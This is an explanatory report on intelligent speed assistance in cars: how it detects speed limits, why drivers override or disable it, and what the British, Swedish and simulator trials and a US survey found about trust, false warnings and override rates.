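# Intelligent speed assistance and how people override imperfect automated advice

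## How speed assistance works and why people override advice

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) is a car system that works out the local speed limit and warns the driver, or holds the car back, when the car exceeds it. The European Union has required ISA on all new cars since July 2024, but the rule lets drivers override it or switch it off. ISA is meant to reduce speeding, and with it the number and severity of crashes.

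ISA is also a good case for studying how people treat automated advice that is usually right but sometimes wrong, because millions of drivers often receive such advice. A road sign frequently shows them the correct speed limit within seconds, and such quick feedback is rare among advisory systems.

### From road sign to warning

An ISA system finds the speed limit, compares it with the car's speed, and then warns the driver or slows the car. Finding the limit is the hard part. A forward-facing camera reads speed limit signs, while satellite positioning places the car on a digital map that stores the limit for each stretch of road. The camera and the map can each supply limits that the other misses. *Enjoy driving with ISA* (2023), by the British transport research organisation TRL, gives the example of a sign hidden behind a hedge, where the camera misses the limit but the map supplies it.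 New limits, however, can take a while to reach the map.

This step produces the perceived speed limit, a term from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), the technical rule for ISA in the EU. The Commission distinguishes it from the "applicable speed limit", the legal maximum for that road and category of vehicle. Ideally the two are the same, and problems with ISA start when they differ.

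The system compares the speed on the speedometer, v, with the perceived speed limit, P, and responds when v is greater than P, give or take a small tolerance. It has no access to the legal limit, L, itself.

Designs differ in what happens next, and the European Commission has described three types on its road safety pages. Informative ISA signals with a light or sound that the car is over the limit. Supportive ISA pushes the accelerator pedal up against the driver's foot, but the driver can press through the resistance. Intervening ISA may cut back the fuel or require a hard kick on the pedal before the car will go faster. Under the current EU rule, every system displays the limit, and the manufacturer adds either a warning or a speed control function, which holds the car at or below the perceived speed limit unless the driver overrides it.

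Stronger responses from ISA are estimated to prevent more serious injuries. Lai, Carsten and Tate estimated in 2012 that intervening ISA in every car could cut serious road injuries by up to 29 per cent. The figure fell to 12 per cent if drivers could choose when to use the system, and to 3 per cent if it only gave advice. *The adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance by private motorists* (Day, Norman and colleagues, 2023) cites these estimates as a reason to study what drivers do with the system once they have it.

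Drivers can override ISA by ignoring the sound or pressing harder on the pedal to go faster than it advises, or they can switch off the warning or the whole system, for one trip or longer. Drivers who override ISA still get the next warning, unlike those who have switched it off. Of the 20 British ISA owners Day and colleagues interviewed, six drove with the system on all the time, eleven used it on particular journeys and three never used it. Overriding and switching off also seem to have partly different causes. In *Predicting drivers' intentions to voluntarily use intelligent speed assistance systems* (2024), a survey of 554 drivers without ISA, the perceived views of other people predicted whether drivers intended to turn the system on, but not whether they intended to override it.

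### Trust, disuse and complacency

Most of the vocabulary for these choices comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed if it fails. They distinguish this attitude from behaviour. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or the effort outweighs the benefit.

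Trust is called well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Drivers overtrust a system when they trust it more than its abilities justify, and distrust it when they trust it less. Trust can also be more or less specific. A driver who has learnt that the car reads fixed signs well and roadwork signs badly, and treats its advice accordingly, is better off than one with a single opinion of the whole system.

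Parasuraman and Riley had named the resulting behaviours in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and they name false alarms as a common cause. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is that some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) also lists causes other than feelings about the machine, including misjudging how useful the automation is and failing to notice that there is a choice.

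For ISA, disuse means ignoring or switching off a system that would have helped. Ignoring a plainly mistaken warning is not disuse, because the driver loses nothing by it. Complacency is a form of misuse in which the driver assumes the system is right and checks too little, for instance by no longer looking out for signs. Around a quarter of the drivers Day and colleagues interviewed, owners and non-owners alike, worried that ISA might dull their skills or attention in this way.

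Warnings need one more distinction, which Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), set out. A warning system conveys something when it sounds and something else when it is silent, and people can respond differently to each. Compliance is acting when the system warns. Reliance is trusting that all is well when it is silent. (Lee and See use "reliance" for any dependence on automation; from here on the word has Meyer's narrower sense.)

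### Two errors on one drive

Suppose a driver commutes at a steady 78 km/h on a main road with a legal limit of 80. A service road with a limit of 50 runs alongside, and the car's camera reads its sign. The perceived speed limit drops to 50 and the warning sounds. This is a false warning because the perceived limit P is below the driver's speed v, which is no higher than the legal limit L. The driver looks for the next sign, sees 80 and carries on. After a week of this, the driver's compliance has worn down and they no longer look for the sign. When the same warning sounds at the edge of a village, where the limit really does fall to 50, the driver ignores that too.

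A car that controls its own speed can slow down suddenly if it reads the limit as lower than it is. One owner told Day and colleagues that the car picked up signs for other lanes and even signs on the backs of lorries: "all of a sudden, I'm slowing from 70 down to 50".

Now suppose the driver does slow down for the village. The council has recently cut the limit outside the school from 50 to 30 km/h, but the map still has the old limit, and the new sign is too dirty for the camera to recognise, though a person can read it. The driver reaches the school at 48 km/h and gets no warning, since the perceived speed limit is 50. This is a missed warning, because v is above L but no higher than P. A driver who still reads the signs will brake anyway, but one who relies on the system will pass the school 18 km/h over the limit, reassured by the 50 shown on the dashboard.

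Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, draws the same contrast in *On-road driving*, saying that limits shown too high can be dangerous and limits shown too low can frustrate drivers. Drivers are also more likely to discover a false warning than a missed one. They hear a false warning, and the next sign shows that it was wrong, but they may never learn of a missed warning unless they get a speeding fine. Many misreadings cause neither a false nor a missed warning, because the car's speed is not between the legal limit and the limit the system perceived. In heavy traffic at 25 km/h, for example, neither mistake on this drive would have affected the warnings.

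False warnings can make up a large share of all warnings even when a system is usually right. Parasuraman and Riley attribute many false alarms to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. In an invented example, an ISA system reads the limit too low for 5 per cent of driving time and correctly for the rest. A driver who always keeps close to the legal limit, but exceeds it for 10 minutes in every 100, gets justified warnings for those 10 minutes. The driver also gets false warnings for 5 per cent of the other 90 minutes, or 4.5 minutes, so nearly a third of the warning time is false. The more law-abiding the driver, the more reason they have to think the system useless. A driver who exceeds the limit for only 2 minutes in 100 gets 2 minutes of justified warnings and 4.9 minutes of false ones, so about seven-tenths of the warning time is false.

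In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether false warnings reduce only compliance and missed warnings reduce only reliance. Each of the 32 students had to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while also pressing a key whenever a gauge left its safe range. Some had help from a spoken alert. For one group, the alert caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. For another, it never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

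Misses appeared to reduce only reliance, while false alarms reduced both responses. Even when the alert was silent, students whose aid gave false alarms tracked the target worse than students with a perfect aid, which suggests that they had gone back to watching the gauge themselves. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid (2.04 against 3.03 on the standard measure of sensitivity).

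The groups had only about eight students each, and no carmaker could sell an ISA system with error rates like these, so the size of the effect is unlikely to carry over to the road, but the direction may well be the same. If so, false warnings would lead drivers to go back to reading the signs, as the law expected them to do all along. Those drivers would lose the system's help, and the extra checking could take attention from the rest of the road.

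### Wrong advice and unwelcome advice

Drivers override ISA for two reasons. Sometimes the system detects a speed limit below the legal one, and the driver knows it is wrong. At other times the system correctly shows a limit of 50, but the driver wants to do 60. The override exists partly to let drivers get past wrong advice, but it also lets them speed when the advice is correct.

Many drivers interviewed by Day and colleagues wanted the override for occasions when the system misread the limit. Around a quarter of the drivers also defended their own speeding on clear roads, at night, or where they thought the limit too cautious. "I only speed when it's safe to speed," one owner said. *Stakeholder perspectives on the adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance* (Day, Norman and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 60 British police officers, insurers, engineers, road safety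 staff and others, most of whom considered inaccurate limits a significant problem with existing systems.

In an emergency, a driver may have a safety reason to override correct advice about the limit, such as accelerating to get clear of a swerving lorry. Rowe, Maurice-Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding intentions to override Intelligent Speed Assistance prior to widespread availability*, think such situations are likely to be very rare, since most evidence links breaking the limit with more crashes. But they mention a simulator study in which ISA without an override could impair overtaking in certain scenarios.

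An override is poor evidence of distrust. A driver can trust ISA to know the speed limit and still override it every morning. An experiment on collision warnings suggests that wrong warnings and unwelcome ones affect trust differently. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee (2007) tested 64 drivers in a simulator. Some had no warning system, some had an accurate one, and the rest had one of two faulty ones. Each faulty system gave 17 alarms, of which only 5 marked a real danger. The other 12 came at random in one system, while in the other they accompanied something the driver could see, such as a car parking ahead, that turned out to need no response. The random alarms lowered trust and compliance, while the unnecessary but understandable ones supported both.

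A warning at 58 in a 50 zone on an empty road resembles the understandable alarms in Lees and Lee's study, since the driver can see the sign and knows what triggered the warning. A false warning from an outdated map seems random to the driver. A misread sign on a service road falls between the two, because the driver may work out the cause and still think less of the system. These parallels are inferences from a different kind of warning. Lees and Lee's drivers also heard far more alarms than they would on a real road, where a field test of collision warnings had recorded about one per 100 miles. If the parallels hold, drivers could lose trust in two ISA systems at quite different rates even if both made the same number of errors.

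### What an override count leaves out

Counting overrides does not show why drivers override ISA. Under the EU rule, manufacturers report the share of time or distance for which drivers observe the perceived speed limit and the share for which they override it. Both shares depend on v and P but not on L. Suppose two cars each show overrides on 10 per cent of the distance. In one car, every override happens on a bypass that the map still treats as a village street. In the other, the driver likes to go fast. The reported figure is the same, although the first case calls for a better map and the second for a change in the driver.

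A single override can have both causes. If the car shows 30 where the legal limit is 40, and the driver is doing 55, the advice is wrong and the driver is also speeding. The share of distance on which drivers "observe" the limit has the same defect. The commuter who passed the school at 48 counts as observing the limit because the perceived speed limit was 50, so the most dangerous moment of that drive is recorded as compliance.

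Asking drivers why they override ISA may not distinguish complaints about its accuracy from a wish to go faster. Rowe and colleagues surveyed 121 British drivers, only six of whom regularly drove a car with any sort of ISA, and used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups answers that tend to go together. Beliefs about overriding fell into two groups, which contributed about equally to drivers' attitudes. One concerned safety and control, such as handling emergencies and avoiding crashes. The other concerned speed, such as overtaking, arriving sooner and enjoying a fast drive. The belief that an override would be useful when ISA gets the limit wrong fell into the speed group, and Rowe and colleagues suggest that these drivers thought of a wrong limit more as a delay than as a danger. However, that belief was the weakest member of the group, only just above the cut-off, and nearly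 everyone in the sample was imagining a system they did not regularly use.

An independent record of the legal limit would settle the matter. Euro NCAP now builds one for its own tests by driving cars fitted with cameras, radar and laser sensors over 2,000 km in at least three countries to establish the true limit at each point. This provides L and P for a test driver, whereas the manufacturers' reports are based on v and P for ordinary owners. Distinguishing wrong advice from unwelcome advice requires all three numbers for the same car on the same stretch of road.

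## The British field trials: who overrode the system, and where

The ISA-UK project lent British drivers a car that automatically kept to the speed limit, and logged how often they overrode the system. Researchers at the University of Leeds ran the trials with the vehicle engineering company MIRA, and the UK Department for Transport paid for them. ISA then stood for "intelligent speed adaptation". The logs have no independent record of the legal limit, and neither do the manufacturers' reports under the EU rule. But the researchers knew who was driving, how each person drove without ISA and what they thought of it, which the manufacturers did not.

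*Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) pooled data from four successive trials, each with 20 drivers using the same 20 converted Skoda Fabias. The first trial used private motorists in and around Leeds, and the second used fleet drivers there, mostly council employees. The other two did the same in Leicestershire, which is more rural. Each driver had a car for four weeks without ISA, sixteen with it and four more without it. The first phase showed how people normally drove, and the last showed whether any change lasted once ISA was off. The analysis covers 79 drivers and 570,660 km, of which 352,109 km were driven with ISA active.

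### A car that held itself to the limit

A computer in the boot took the speed limit from a stored map, not from a camera. The map covered every road in the trial area and motorways and trunk roads across Great Britain. Once the car came within 10 per cent of the limit, the computer calculated how much throttle would hold the car at the limit, compared this with the driver's pedal position, and passed the smaller value to the engine. If the car still went more than 2 per cent over, the system braked gently. The pedal also vibrated when the driver pressed much too hard.

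Drivers could override the system by pressing a red button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator to the floor. The car then beeped, and a circle around the displayed limit disappeared. *Executive Summary of Project Results* (Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues, 2008) explains that speed control came back when the car dropped below the limit or entered a new speed limit zone, or when the driver pressed a second button. A driver who wanted to speed all day therefore had to keep overriding. An emergency button disabled ISA until the driver turned off the ignition, but it was meant only for faults, so we can learn very little from the trials about drivers switching the system off rather than overriding it.

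### Speeding and overriding by type of road

All figures in this table are percentages of the distance driven on roads with that limit.

| Speed limit | Over the limit before ISA | Over the limit with ISA | Over the limit after ISA | ISA overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 43.2 | 42.4 | 46.8 | 13.3 |
| 30 mph | 39.5 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 8.1 |
| 40 mph | 28.4 | 23.9 | 28.5 | 7.7 |
| 50 mph | 27.8 | 24.1 | 28.7 | 7.0 |
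| 60 mph | 6.8 | 5.7 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| 70 mph | 31.3 | 24.5 | 33.0 | 16.3 |

Speeding fell significantly on 30, 40, 50 and 70 mph roads. Data for 20 mph zones are limited because only half the drivers ever entered one. On 60 mph roads, which are mostly rural single carriageways, bends and traffic already kept most drivers below the limit.

On 30 mph roads, the share of distance driven over the limit fell from 39.5 to 35.0 per cent, a small drop for a system built to hold the car at the limit. Overrides explain only part of why the drop was so small. Drivers had overridden ISA for only 8 per cent of the distance, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining speeding happened while speed control was active. Lai and colleagues had set the throttle cut-off loosely so that the car could reach the limit uphill, which let it creep over the limit on the flat or downhill. The car also took a while to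 slow down after entering a zone with a lower limit.

ISA reduced large excesses over the speed limit more than it reduced average speeds. The 85th percentile speed, which drivers stayed at or below for 85 per cent of the distance, fell from 34.7 to 32.2 mph on 30 mph roads and from 78.0 to 73.7 mph on 70 mph roads.

Combining the override shares with the distances driven on each type of road suggests that drivers overrode the system for about 9 per cent of the total distance. Nearly half of that overridden distance was on 70 mph roads, which made up 28 per cent of the driving. On 30 mph roads, the overridden distance was about a fifth of the distance people had driven over the limit before they had ISA, compared with about half on 70 mph roads. The comparison is rough, because someone doing 32 in a 30 zone often had no need to override. Still, drivers seem to have been much more willing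 to override the system on fast roads. More of the speeding in town was probably slight or absent-minded, and not worth pressing a button to continue.

Lai and colleagues were nevertheless concerned about the 8 per cent in town, where a speeding car is most likely to meet pedestrians and cyclists.

Drivers also overrode ISA more often as they got used to it. The logged number of overrides per 500 km rose with the distance driven, and Lai and colleagues found no consistent point at which it levelled off. In questionnaires, however, drivers reported no further increase after the first month. The logs are the better evidence, so a four-month average may understate how often people would override a system they owned for years.

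### Who overrode it

Before the trial, a questionnaire measured how strongly each driver intended to exceed speed limits. Lai and colleagues called those above the median "intenders" and the rest "non-intenders". The next table shows the percentage of distance each group drove with ISA overridden.

| Drivers | 30 mph roads | 70 mph roads |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 9.3 | 18.3 |
| Women | 6.6 | 12.9 |
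| Under 40 | 10.3 | 20.5 |
| 40 and over | 6.6 | 13.4 |
| Intenders | 7.8 | 20.1 |
| Non-intenders | 8.4 | 11.8 |
| Private motorists | 10.6 | 13.8 |
| Fleet drivers | 5.5 | 19.6 |

Lai and colleagues concluded from such figures that there was a "general tendency for those who need it most to use it least". The evidence supports this well for age and sex. Men and younger drivers spent more of their distance over the limit than women and older drivers, and also overrode ISA more, both in town and on fast roads.

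For drivers who said they intended to speed, the conclusion holds only on 50 and 70 mph roads, where they overrode more than other drivers. On 30 and 40 mph roads they overrode slightly less. Lai and colleagues describe them as overriding selectively rather than driving aggressively all the time. Part of the explanation may be that intentions reported in the questionnaire explained only 11 per cent of the variation in how much people actually sped. Fleet drivers showed a similar pattern. They complied more in town than the other group did, but less on motorways. Lai and colleagues suggest that employers may have stressed the importance of urban limits, but nobody tested this.

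These group differences are based on few people. Only six of the 79 drivers were younger women who intended to speed, and high-mileage drivers counted for more because the analysis did not weight drivers equally. Lai and colleagues report the override shares without significance tests, so a gap of two or three percentage points could come from a few drivers.

ISA still reduced speeding in the groups that overrode it more. It appeared to reduce speeding more among men than among women, and more among younger drivers than older ones. It worked about equally well for intenders and non-intenders. The people who overrode most had been speeding more without ISA, and they did not override it for most of the distance they drove.

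### What lasted after ISA was gone

Drivers went back to speeding as soon as the researchers turned ISA off, so sixteen weeks of driving at or near the limit had not formed a habit. The share of distance driven over the limit did not differ significantly between the first month and the last on any type of road.

Drivers' intention to speed was significantly lower at the end of the final month than before the trial. They were less likely to believe that speeding would get them to their destination sooner, but more likely to believe that it would make them feel good. Satisfaction with ISA fell in the first month of use, then rose, and was highest once drivers no longer had the system.

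Drivers also reported fewer driving violations, a category that includes speeding. The number they reported stayed low in the last month, even though their logged speeding had returned to its old level. People who have come to approve of speed limits may say they drive better than they do. Researchers who survey ISA users without access to their speed records could easily mistake a change of opinion for a change of behaviour.

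Carsten and colleagues report on a driver whose attitude and behaviour diverged the other way. They fitted a similar system to a delivery truck, which he drove on his usual round for nine weeks, six of them with ISA on. He disliked it from the start, and his trust in it kept falling. He said he would not have it in his truck even if using it were voluntary. Yet he overrode it for less than 1 per cent of his distance at any speed limit, and his speeding fell.

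### Map errors, overtaking and pressure from behind

The trials provide little direct evidence of how drivers reacted to wrong limits. Drivers reported braking and checking the speedometer more than they had expected, and they also overrode ISA more than they had expected. Lai and colleagues suggest that misplaced limits in the map could explain both findings, since a driver who sees one limit on a sign and another on the display has to check which one the car is following. This is plausible, but it is the researchers' interpretation, and the logs cannot be used to test it because they measure speeding against the limit in the map.

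A clearer complaint was that ISA made overtaking harder and stopped drivers accelerating out of danger. These beliefs weakened with experience but did not disappear. This seems odd, because pressing the pedal to the floor, as many people do when they overtake, would have overridden the system. Drivers may have disliked having to think about the override in the middle of a manoeuvre.

The project also tested a version without an override in a driving simulator. Drivers overtook less often, abandoned more attempts and cut back in more sharply in front of the slower car. Lai and colleagues blame poor judgement and a habit of speeding to get past, rather than ISA itself. That distinction matters less for safety than they imply, at least until drivers adapt, because the system would be used by drivers with the same judgement and habits.

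Drivers felt more frustrated and more at risk with ISA where they had the most opportunity to speed, such as on motorways and in fast-moving traffic. They felt safer with it near pedestrian crossings and where there were many children.

Drivers also thought their journeys took longer and felt pressure from other traffic when they kept to the limit and the cars around them did not. The pressure eased over the months, but it made drivers, especially intenders, more inclined to override ISA than they had expected. A driver who overrides ISA for this reason may accept the limit but not want a van close behind, which is different from thinking the car has the limit wrong or simply wanting to go faster.

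In the last three trials, the researchers asked drivers whether they would want ISA in their own cars. If its use were voluntary, 54 per cent would have it installed, including 65 per cent of non-intenders and 45 per cent of intenders. Of all the drivers, 62 per cent approved of making it compulsory in all new cars. Some may have been more willing to accept ISA if everyone else had it too, though the questionnaire did not cover their reasons.

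### When drivers choose whether to have it on

ISA-UK drivers had speed control by default and could override it temporarily. In *Would those who need ISA, use it?*, Jamson (2006) studied a system that gave drivers more choice. It was on at the start of each drive, but at every change of speed limit the driver chose whether to accept the new limit or drive without speed control. Jamson told participants to use it as much or as little as they liked. Ten people drove a 35 km route in a simulator, once without ISA and three times with it available. Eight others drove a 70 km route on real roads, once without ISA and twice with it available.

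Overall, drivers had ISA on for about half of their driving time. On real roads they had it on for about 60 per cent of the time, and this share fell from the first drive to the second. The road drivers were not speeding for most of the time they had ISA off, and they exceeded the limit with it off for only about 10 per cent of their driving time. ISA-UK drivers overrode their system for a similar share, 9 per cent, but of distance rather than time.

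On one stretch, where a rural road dropped from 60 to 30 mph (96 to 48 km/h), drivers had ISA on only about 30 per cent of the time, and many sped while it was off. They told Jamson that they felt pressured by traffic behind them and uncomfortable driving at the limit.

On real roads, the drivers who sped more without ISA also used it less, with a correlation of −0.43. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.) Jamson concludes that the drivers who would benefit most from ISA choose not to use it, and that those who admitted to enjoying speeding used it less. The evidence is weak. In the simulator the correlation was −0.05, which is close to zero. On the road, speeding habits reported in a questionnaire, as opposed to measured speed, had only a small, non-significant correlation with use (−0.20). Jamson marks the −0.43 as statistically significant, but with eight independent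 drivers a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.64 to be significant, even on a one-sided test. The result is in the same direction as those of the larger ISA-UK trials, but on its own it would not be enough to base a policy on.

Jamson cites a precedent for this idea in seat belt research. Evans called it "selective recruitment" in 1985, after finding in American crash records that drivers in more severe crashes were less likely to have been wearing a belt.

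### How selection reduces the benefit

The share of time that people have ISA on overstates how much speeding it prevents, for two reasons. One is that faster drivers use it less. Let s be the share of distance on which a driver would speed without ISA, and u the share for which it is on. If ISA prevents all speeding while it is on, and drivers do not time their use around their wish to speed, each driver's speeding falls by s × u. Across all drivers, the average reduction is

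mean(s × u) = mean(s) × mean(u) + cov(s, u),

where the last term, the covariance, is negative if people who speed more use ISA less.

In an invented example, half of all drivers speed for 10 km in every 100 and have ISA on for 80 per cent of their driving. The other half speed for 40 km in every 100 and have it on for 40 per cent. Over 100 km each, ISA prevents 8 km of speeding by a driver in the first group and 16 km by a driver in the second. Together that is 24 km out of 50, or 48 per cent, which is moderately less than the average use of 60 per cent. The fast drivers still account for two-thirds of the speeding prevented, which helps explain how ISA could prevent so much speeding by the young men in the British trials who overrode it so often.

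The other reason is timing, which can reduce ISA's benefit far more. A driver who speeds for 40 km in every 100 and turns ISA off for exactly those 40 km has it on for 60 per cent of the distance but gets no benefit from it.

Jamson's road drivers had ISA on for about 30 per cent of the time on the rural 30 mph stretch, yet the share of time they spent at least 10 per cent over the limit hardly changed. It was 38.2 per cent without ISA, then 38.6 and 37.6 per cent with it available. On urban 30 mph roads, where they had ISA on for roughly 60 per cent of the time, the same measure fell from 18.5 to about 13 per cent, a reduction of 30 per cent. If drivers had turned ISA on and off regardless of whether they wanted to speed, the expected reduction would have been about 60 per cent, so selective use may have removed about half the benefit. With eight drivers this is only an illustration, but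 it shows why usage alone is a poor measure of safety.

The design of the override affects how much protection drivers lose by using it. Jamson's drivers spent about 30 per cent of their time within the limit with ISA off, when it would barely have restricted them and could have prevented speeding through inattention. In the ISA-UK cars, speed control returned as soon as the driver slowed below the limit, so drivers could speed deliberately without losing protection against accidental speeding for the rest of the journey.

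### Borrowed cars and volunteer drivers

ISA-UK probably understates how much the general public would override the system. The private motorists had answered newspaper advertisements, and all the drivers got a car for six months, with tax, insurance and servicing paid. The drivers were aged 22 to 60, and the researchers excluded people with convictions for offences such as drink-driving, or with more than two accidents in the previous three years. If overriding is most common among the riskiest drivers, this selection removed many of those who would have overridden most. The drivers also knew that the car was recording them.

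The small number of ISA cars biased the results in the opposite direction, towards more overriding. There were never more than 20 on the road at once, so their drivers were nearly always surrounded by people free to speed. If most cars had ISA, drivers keeping to the limit would face less pressure from those behind them and have one less reason to override.

The trials had no comparison group that drove for six months without ISA, but speeding fell when the researchers turned the system on and rose again when they turned it off. The seasons or growing familiarity with the car would not easily produce that pattern. The overall effect on speed is therefore the most secure finding, while the differences between groups of drivers are less certain.

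The map also made the trial conditions easier than those most drivers would face. The researchers had coded every road in the trial area and chosen people who did at least 80 per cent of their driving there. When the system could not establish the limit, it displayed two question marks. Lai and colleagues say the limits were generally reliable and most errors came from wrongly positioned signs in the map, which would usually affect only a short stretch of road. The trials are therefore good evidence of how people treat advice that is mostly right but unwelcome, though not of how the same people would have behaved after weeks of false warnings.

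The 9 per cent figure also does not predict how often people override ISA in today's cars. The trial cars cut the throttle and braked, so drivers had to act deliberately to speed by more than a little. Many current systems only warn, so drivers can override them without doing anything. Current cars also have cameras, which add a source of error that the trial cars lacked.

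## Sounds, pedal resistance and speed control compared

Exceeding the limit takes more effort with a resisting pedal or speed control than with a warning sound, which a driver can ignore. The extra effort should reduce speeding, but it may also make drivers quicker to switch the system off.

### A resisting pedal in Lund

In 1999 the Swedish Road Administration began large trials of ISA in four cities. In Lund, one of the four, researchers fitted 284 cars with an "active accelerator pedal", which resisted the driver's foot, though drivers could override it by pressing harder. The system took speed limits from a digital map and worked on roads with limits of 30, 50 and 70 km/h. It came on whenever a car started in or entered Lund, and drivers could not switch it off inside the city. Outside, they could choose whether to use it.

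*The effects of Large Scale use of active accelerator pedal* (Várhelyi, Hjälmdahl and colleagues, 2002) compared a month of driving before the pedal came on with the 5 to 11 months after. In preliminary results, mean speeds between junctions on main streets fell by 2.0 km/h. The test cars slowed by 1.6 km/h on average, while other traffic in the city did not slow. Journeys took no longer, with an average speed including stops of 34.2 km/h before and 34.4 km/h with the pedal, presumably because city drivers lose far more time at junctions than they gain by speeding between them. The drivers still believed their journeys took longer, as ISA-UK drivers later did.

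Forty per cent of drivers said the best thing about the pedal was not having to remember the limit, and drivers often let their foot rest on the resistance. They said they looked at the speedometer less. They also said they paid more attention to speed limit signs outside Lund but less within it, so in the city they were relying on the map to have the correct limits.

In other respects, opinions of the pedal worsened over the months. Drivers felt more controlled, more frustrated and more in the way of other traffic, and they increasingly wanted to switch the pedal off. They said they overrode it significantly more often towards the end. The amount they would pay to keep it fell by about a fifth, to around 90 euros. About seven in ten of those who gave an opinion beforehand had favoured the pedal, and those who had opposed it tended to override it more.

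Faulty equipment explains some of this discontent. Forty-seven per cent of drivers had to take their car back to the workshop because the system had broken down. Those who had no technical problems did not find the pedal frustrating or laborious, and they rated it more highly than anyone else. Drivers who disliked the pedal may have been more likely to notice and report faults, which would exaggerate the contrast. But Várhelyi and colleagues recommended using only two or three makes or types of car in future trials, which suggests that faults depended partly on which car people owned. Because these faults were breakdowns, the trial does not show how people respond to a working system that gets the speed limit wrong.

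### Five designs in a simulator

Lund's drivers tried only one design, whereas *ISA Interface Study* (Carsten, Ezenwa and colleagues, 2020) compared five in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Thirty people, half of them women and with an average age of 43.5, drove the same 14.3 km route six times, first without ISA and then once with each design. The order of the designs varied from person to person. The route included every British speed limit from 20 to 70 mph, and the road ahead stayed clear so that drivers could choose their own speed. Recorded phone messages, such as one from a courier approaching the driver's house, encouraged them to hurry. Drivers could override every design but could not switch any of them off.

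All five designs displayed the speed limit, chimed when it changed and flashed the sign when the driver exceeded it, but they differed in what else they did. The table gives average ratings of usefulness and satisfaction on a scale from −2 to 2, where higher is better. Drivers rated annoyance from −50 (very pleasant) to 50 (very annoying), once as if they were alone and once as if they had a passenger.

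| Design | Response above the limit | Usefulness | Satisfaction | Annoyance alone | Annoyance with passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Three beeps every five seconds | 0.61 | −0.78 | 15.5 | 24.4 |
| Resisting pedal | Pedal pushes back, then eases once the car is 6 per cent over | 0.83 | −0.08 | 3.2 | −1.5 |
| Vibrating pedal | Pedal vibrates until the speed drops | 0.59 | −0.80 | 22.3 | 23.3 |
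| Speed control with vibration | Car holds the limit; pedal vibrates if the driver exceeds it | 0.85 | −0.53 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| Speed control alone | Car holds the limit | 0.85 | 0.23 | −3.5 | −13.3 |

Drivers rated all five designs somewhat useful, with no significant differences between them. Satisfaction varied much more. Speed control alone was the only design with a positive score, which was significantly higher than the scores for the sound and the vibrating pedal.

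Speed control probably did well because it kept the car within the limit for the driver. With a sound or a vibration, drivers have to do this themselves, and they get another signal each time the speed creeps up. Carsten and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to control the pedal precisely enough to stop it vibrating. Speed control was also easy to override. A driver who pushed the pedal down quickly, by at least 30 per cent of its travel within a quarter of a second, could then speed without interference until the car dropped below the limit or entered a zone with a higher limit. The satisfaction score was much lower when the pedal vibrated during an override.

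Passengers can also hear the sound. Drivers rated it significantly more annoying when they imagined having a passenger, no doubt because the passenger would know from the beeps that they were speeding. Speed control alone became more pleasant with an imagined passenger, who would probably not notice it.

The effect on speed was less clear, as none of the designs significantly changed the average speed over the whole route. The vibrating pedal did best on particular roads, significantly lowering average speeds where the limit was 30 or 40 mph. The sound did so on 30 mph roads, and speed control with vibration did so on 20 and 30 mph roads. Speed control alone, the drivers' favourite, did not significantly lower the average speed at any limit. One reason may be that these drivers mostly kept to the limits anyway. Average speed is also a poor measure of a system that only prevents speeding,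 because if a driver usually does 28 mph in a 30 mph zone and occasionally 35, preventing the 35s barely changes the average.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaigning organisation, had commissioned the study. Its policy briefing, *Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Interface Study* (2020), nevertheless calls speed control alone the most effective design because drivers found it the most acceptable. The reasoning is that drivers switch off an annoying system, which then prevents nothing. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because nobody in the simulator could switch ISA off. There was later disagreement over whether the EU should have allowed sound warnings at all.

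The simulator also supplied the correct limit every time, changing it just as the car passed the sign. If the car misreads a sign, a sound is only annoying, but speed control slows the car. Wrong limits could therefore make the drivers' favorite design their least favorite. The Leeds ratings show how people feel about being held to the true limit for a few minutes, not how they would feel about living with an imperfect map.

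### Judging a system before using it

Americans who had only read or heard a description of ISA ranked the designs quite differently. In 2023, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, surveyed 1,802 drivers. Each got a description of just one design: a warning, a resisting pedal or speed control. Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *ISA in the USA*, report the percentage who agreed with each statement below.

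| Statement | Warning | Resisting pedal | Speed control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISA would be acceptable | 63.8 | 50.0 | 51.5 |
| I would keep it turned on | 60.6 | 47.9 | 44.8 |
| Acceptable if it acts at 1–2 mph over the limit | 33.2 | 30.2 | 24.8 |
| Acceptable if it acts at 5 mph over | 52.4 | 39.1 | 33.5 |
| Acceptable if it acts at 10 mph over | 79.2 | 57.7 | 54.4 |

Nearly half of those who considered pedal resistance or speed control expected to override it often. Reagan and Cicchino conclude from estimates by Lai, Carsten and Tate that American drivers are most likely to accept the design that would do the least good.

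Some of the preference for warnings may come from how the survey described them. The warning in the survey was "unobtrusive" and stopped after 30 seconds even if the driver kept speeding, whereas the beeps in Leeds continued for as long as the driver was over the limit. Only the warning's description included a promise that the system recorded nothing about the driver, which gave people worried about surveillance another reason to prefer it.

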